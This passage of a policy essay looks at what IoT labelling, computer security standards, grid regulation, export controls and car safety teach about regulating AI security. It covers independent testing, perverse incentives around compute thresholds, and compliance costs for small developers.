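Independent testing and enforced updates both need an outside authority. Morgner and Benenson argue that a standards body cannot supervise the testing laboratories itself, because it wants products to reach the market quickly. They propose that a body with no commercial interest set the exact tests and punish laboratories that skimp on testing. The American label comes fairly close to this because the FCC keeps the final say, although the ioXt Alliance leads the scheme and is also in line to issue labels.

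They wanted an update policy that sets deadlines for repairs and specifies who takes over if the manufacturer disappears. A company that neglected its old products would be unable to certify new ones. This threat could work on a light-bulb maker with a new model to sell every year, but it would have less force against the anonymous owner of an abandoned MCP server. No developer can update a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's computer, so the security of those models depends on what the developer does before release.

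### Sixty years of security standards

Some people doubt that better rules would help much. Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former NSA general counsel, reviews the history of computer security standards in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft. Defence and intelligence agencies began to worry about security in the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at once. Experts proposed standards, with tests to enforce them. Baker calls the result "at best a partial success" and expects AI standards to succeed and fail in similar ways.

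Baker's history suggests that ignorant consumers are not the only reason security standards fall short. The first customers for these standards were among the best-informed and richest buyers in the world and had a strong interest in security, but they still did not get reliable protection. So AI standards could disappoint even if every buyer were as careful as an intelligence agency. Baker does not offer a better method, though, and describes standards and testing as the closest thing to an answer. Microsoft's *AI testing and evaluation learnings from cybersecurity* is more hopeful. In it, Tori Westerhoff of the company's AI red team credits cybersecurity with creating a shared language for risk.

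Rules can also make security worse. American electricity regulators required power companies to protect critical equipment against hackers but did not let them pass the cost on to customers. The rule covered any plant that could start up while the rest of the grid was down, an ability that often depended on diesel generators. Leverett and colleagues report that some managers removed the generators to avoid the cost of complying, leaving the grid less able to recover from a blackout.

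An AI rule could go wrong in a similar way. If strict security applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer may use slightly less. A rule that applies only to models with a dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to look for that ability.

Mandates can also preserve bad practice. Export controls once limited the strength of encryption, and Leverett and colleagues blame those controls for remote car keys that thieves can easily crack. ZigBee's certification rules similarly forced careful manufacturers to include touchlink. These cases are a strong argument against writing particular techniques into law, especially for AI, where methods of attack change within months. The argument is weaker against a rule that specifies which attackers a developer must stop and lets the developer choose how.

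The cost of compliance can favour large firms. Mandalari and Stocker fear that the Cyber Resilience Act will concentrate the market by burdening small manufacturers, which lack their rivals' legal and security teams. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But weights stolen from a small company are just as dangerous, so an exemption based on size works only while small companies do not have the most capable models.

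Car safety is the best precedent for regulation. Manufacturers spent decades competing over chrome trim instead of fitting seat belts, until governments intervened. By 2017, road deaths in the EU had halved in 15 years. Leverett and colleagues attribute the fall to liability, testing before sale and detailed accident records. AI regulators have a harder job, because a rule that stopped attackers last year may not stop them now.
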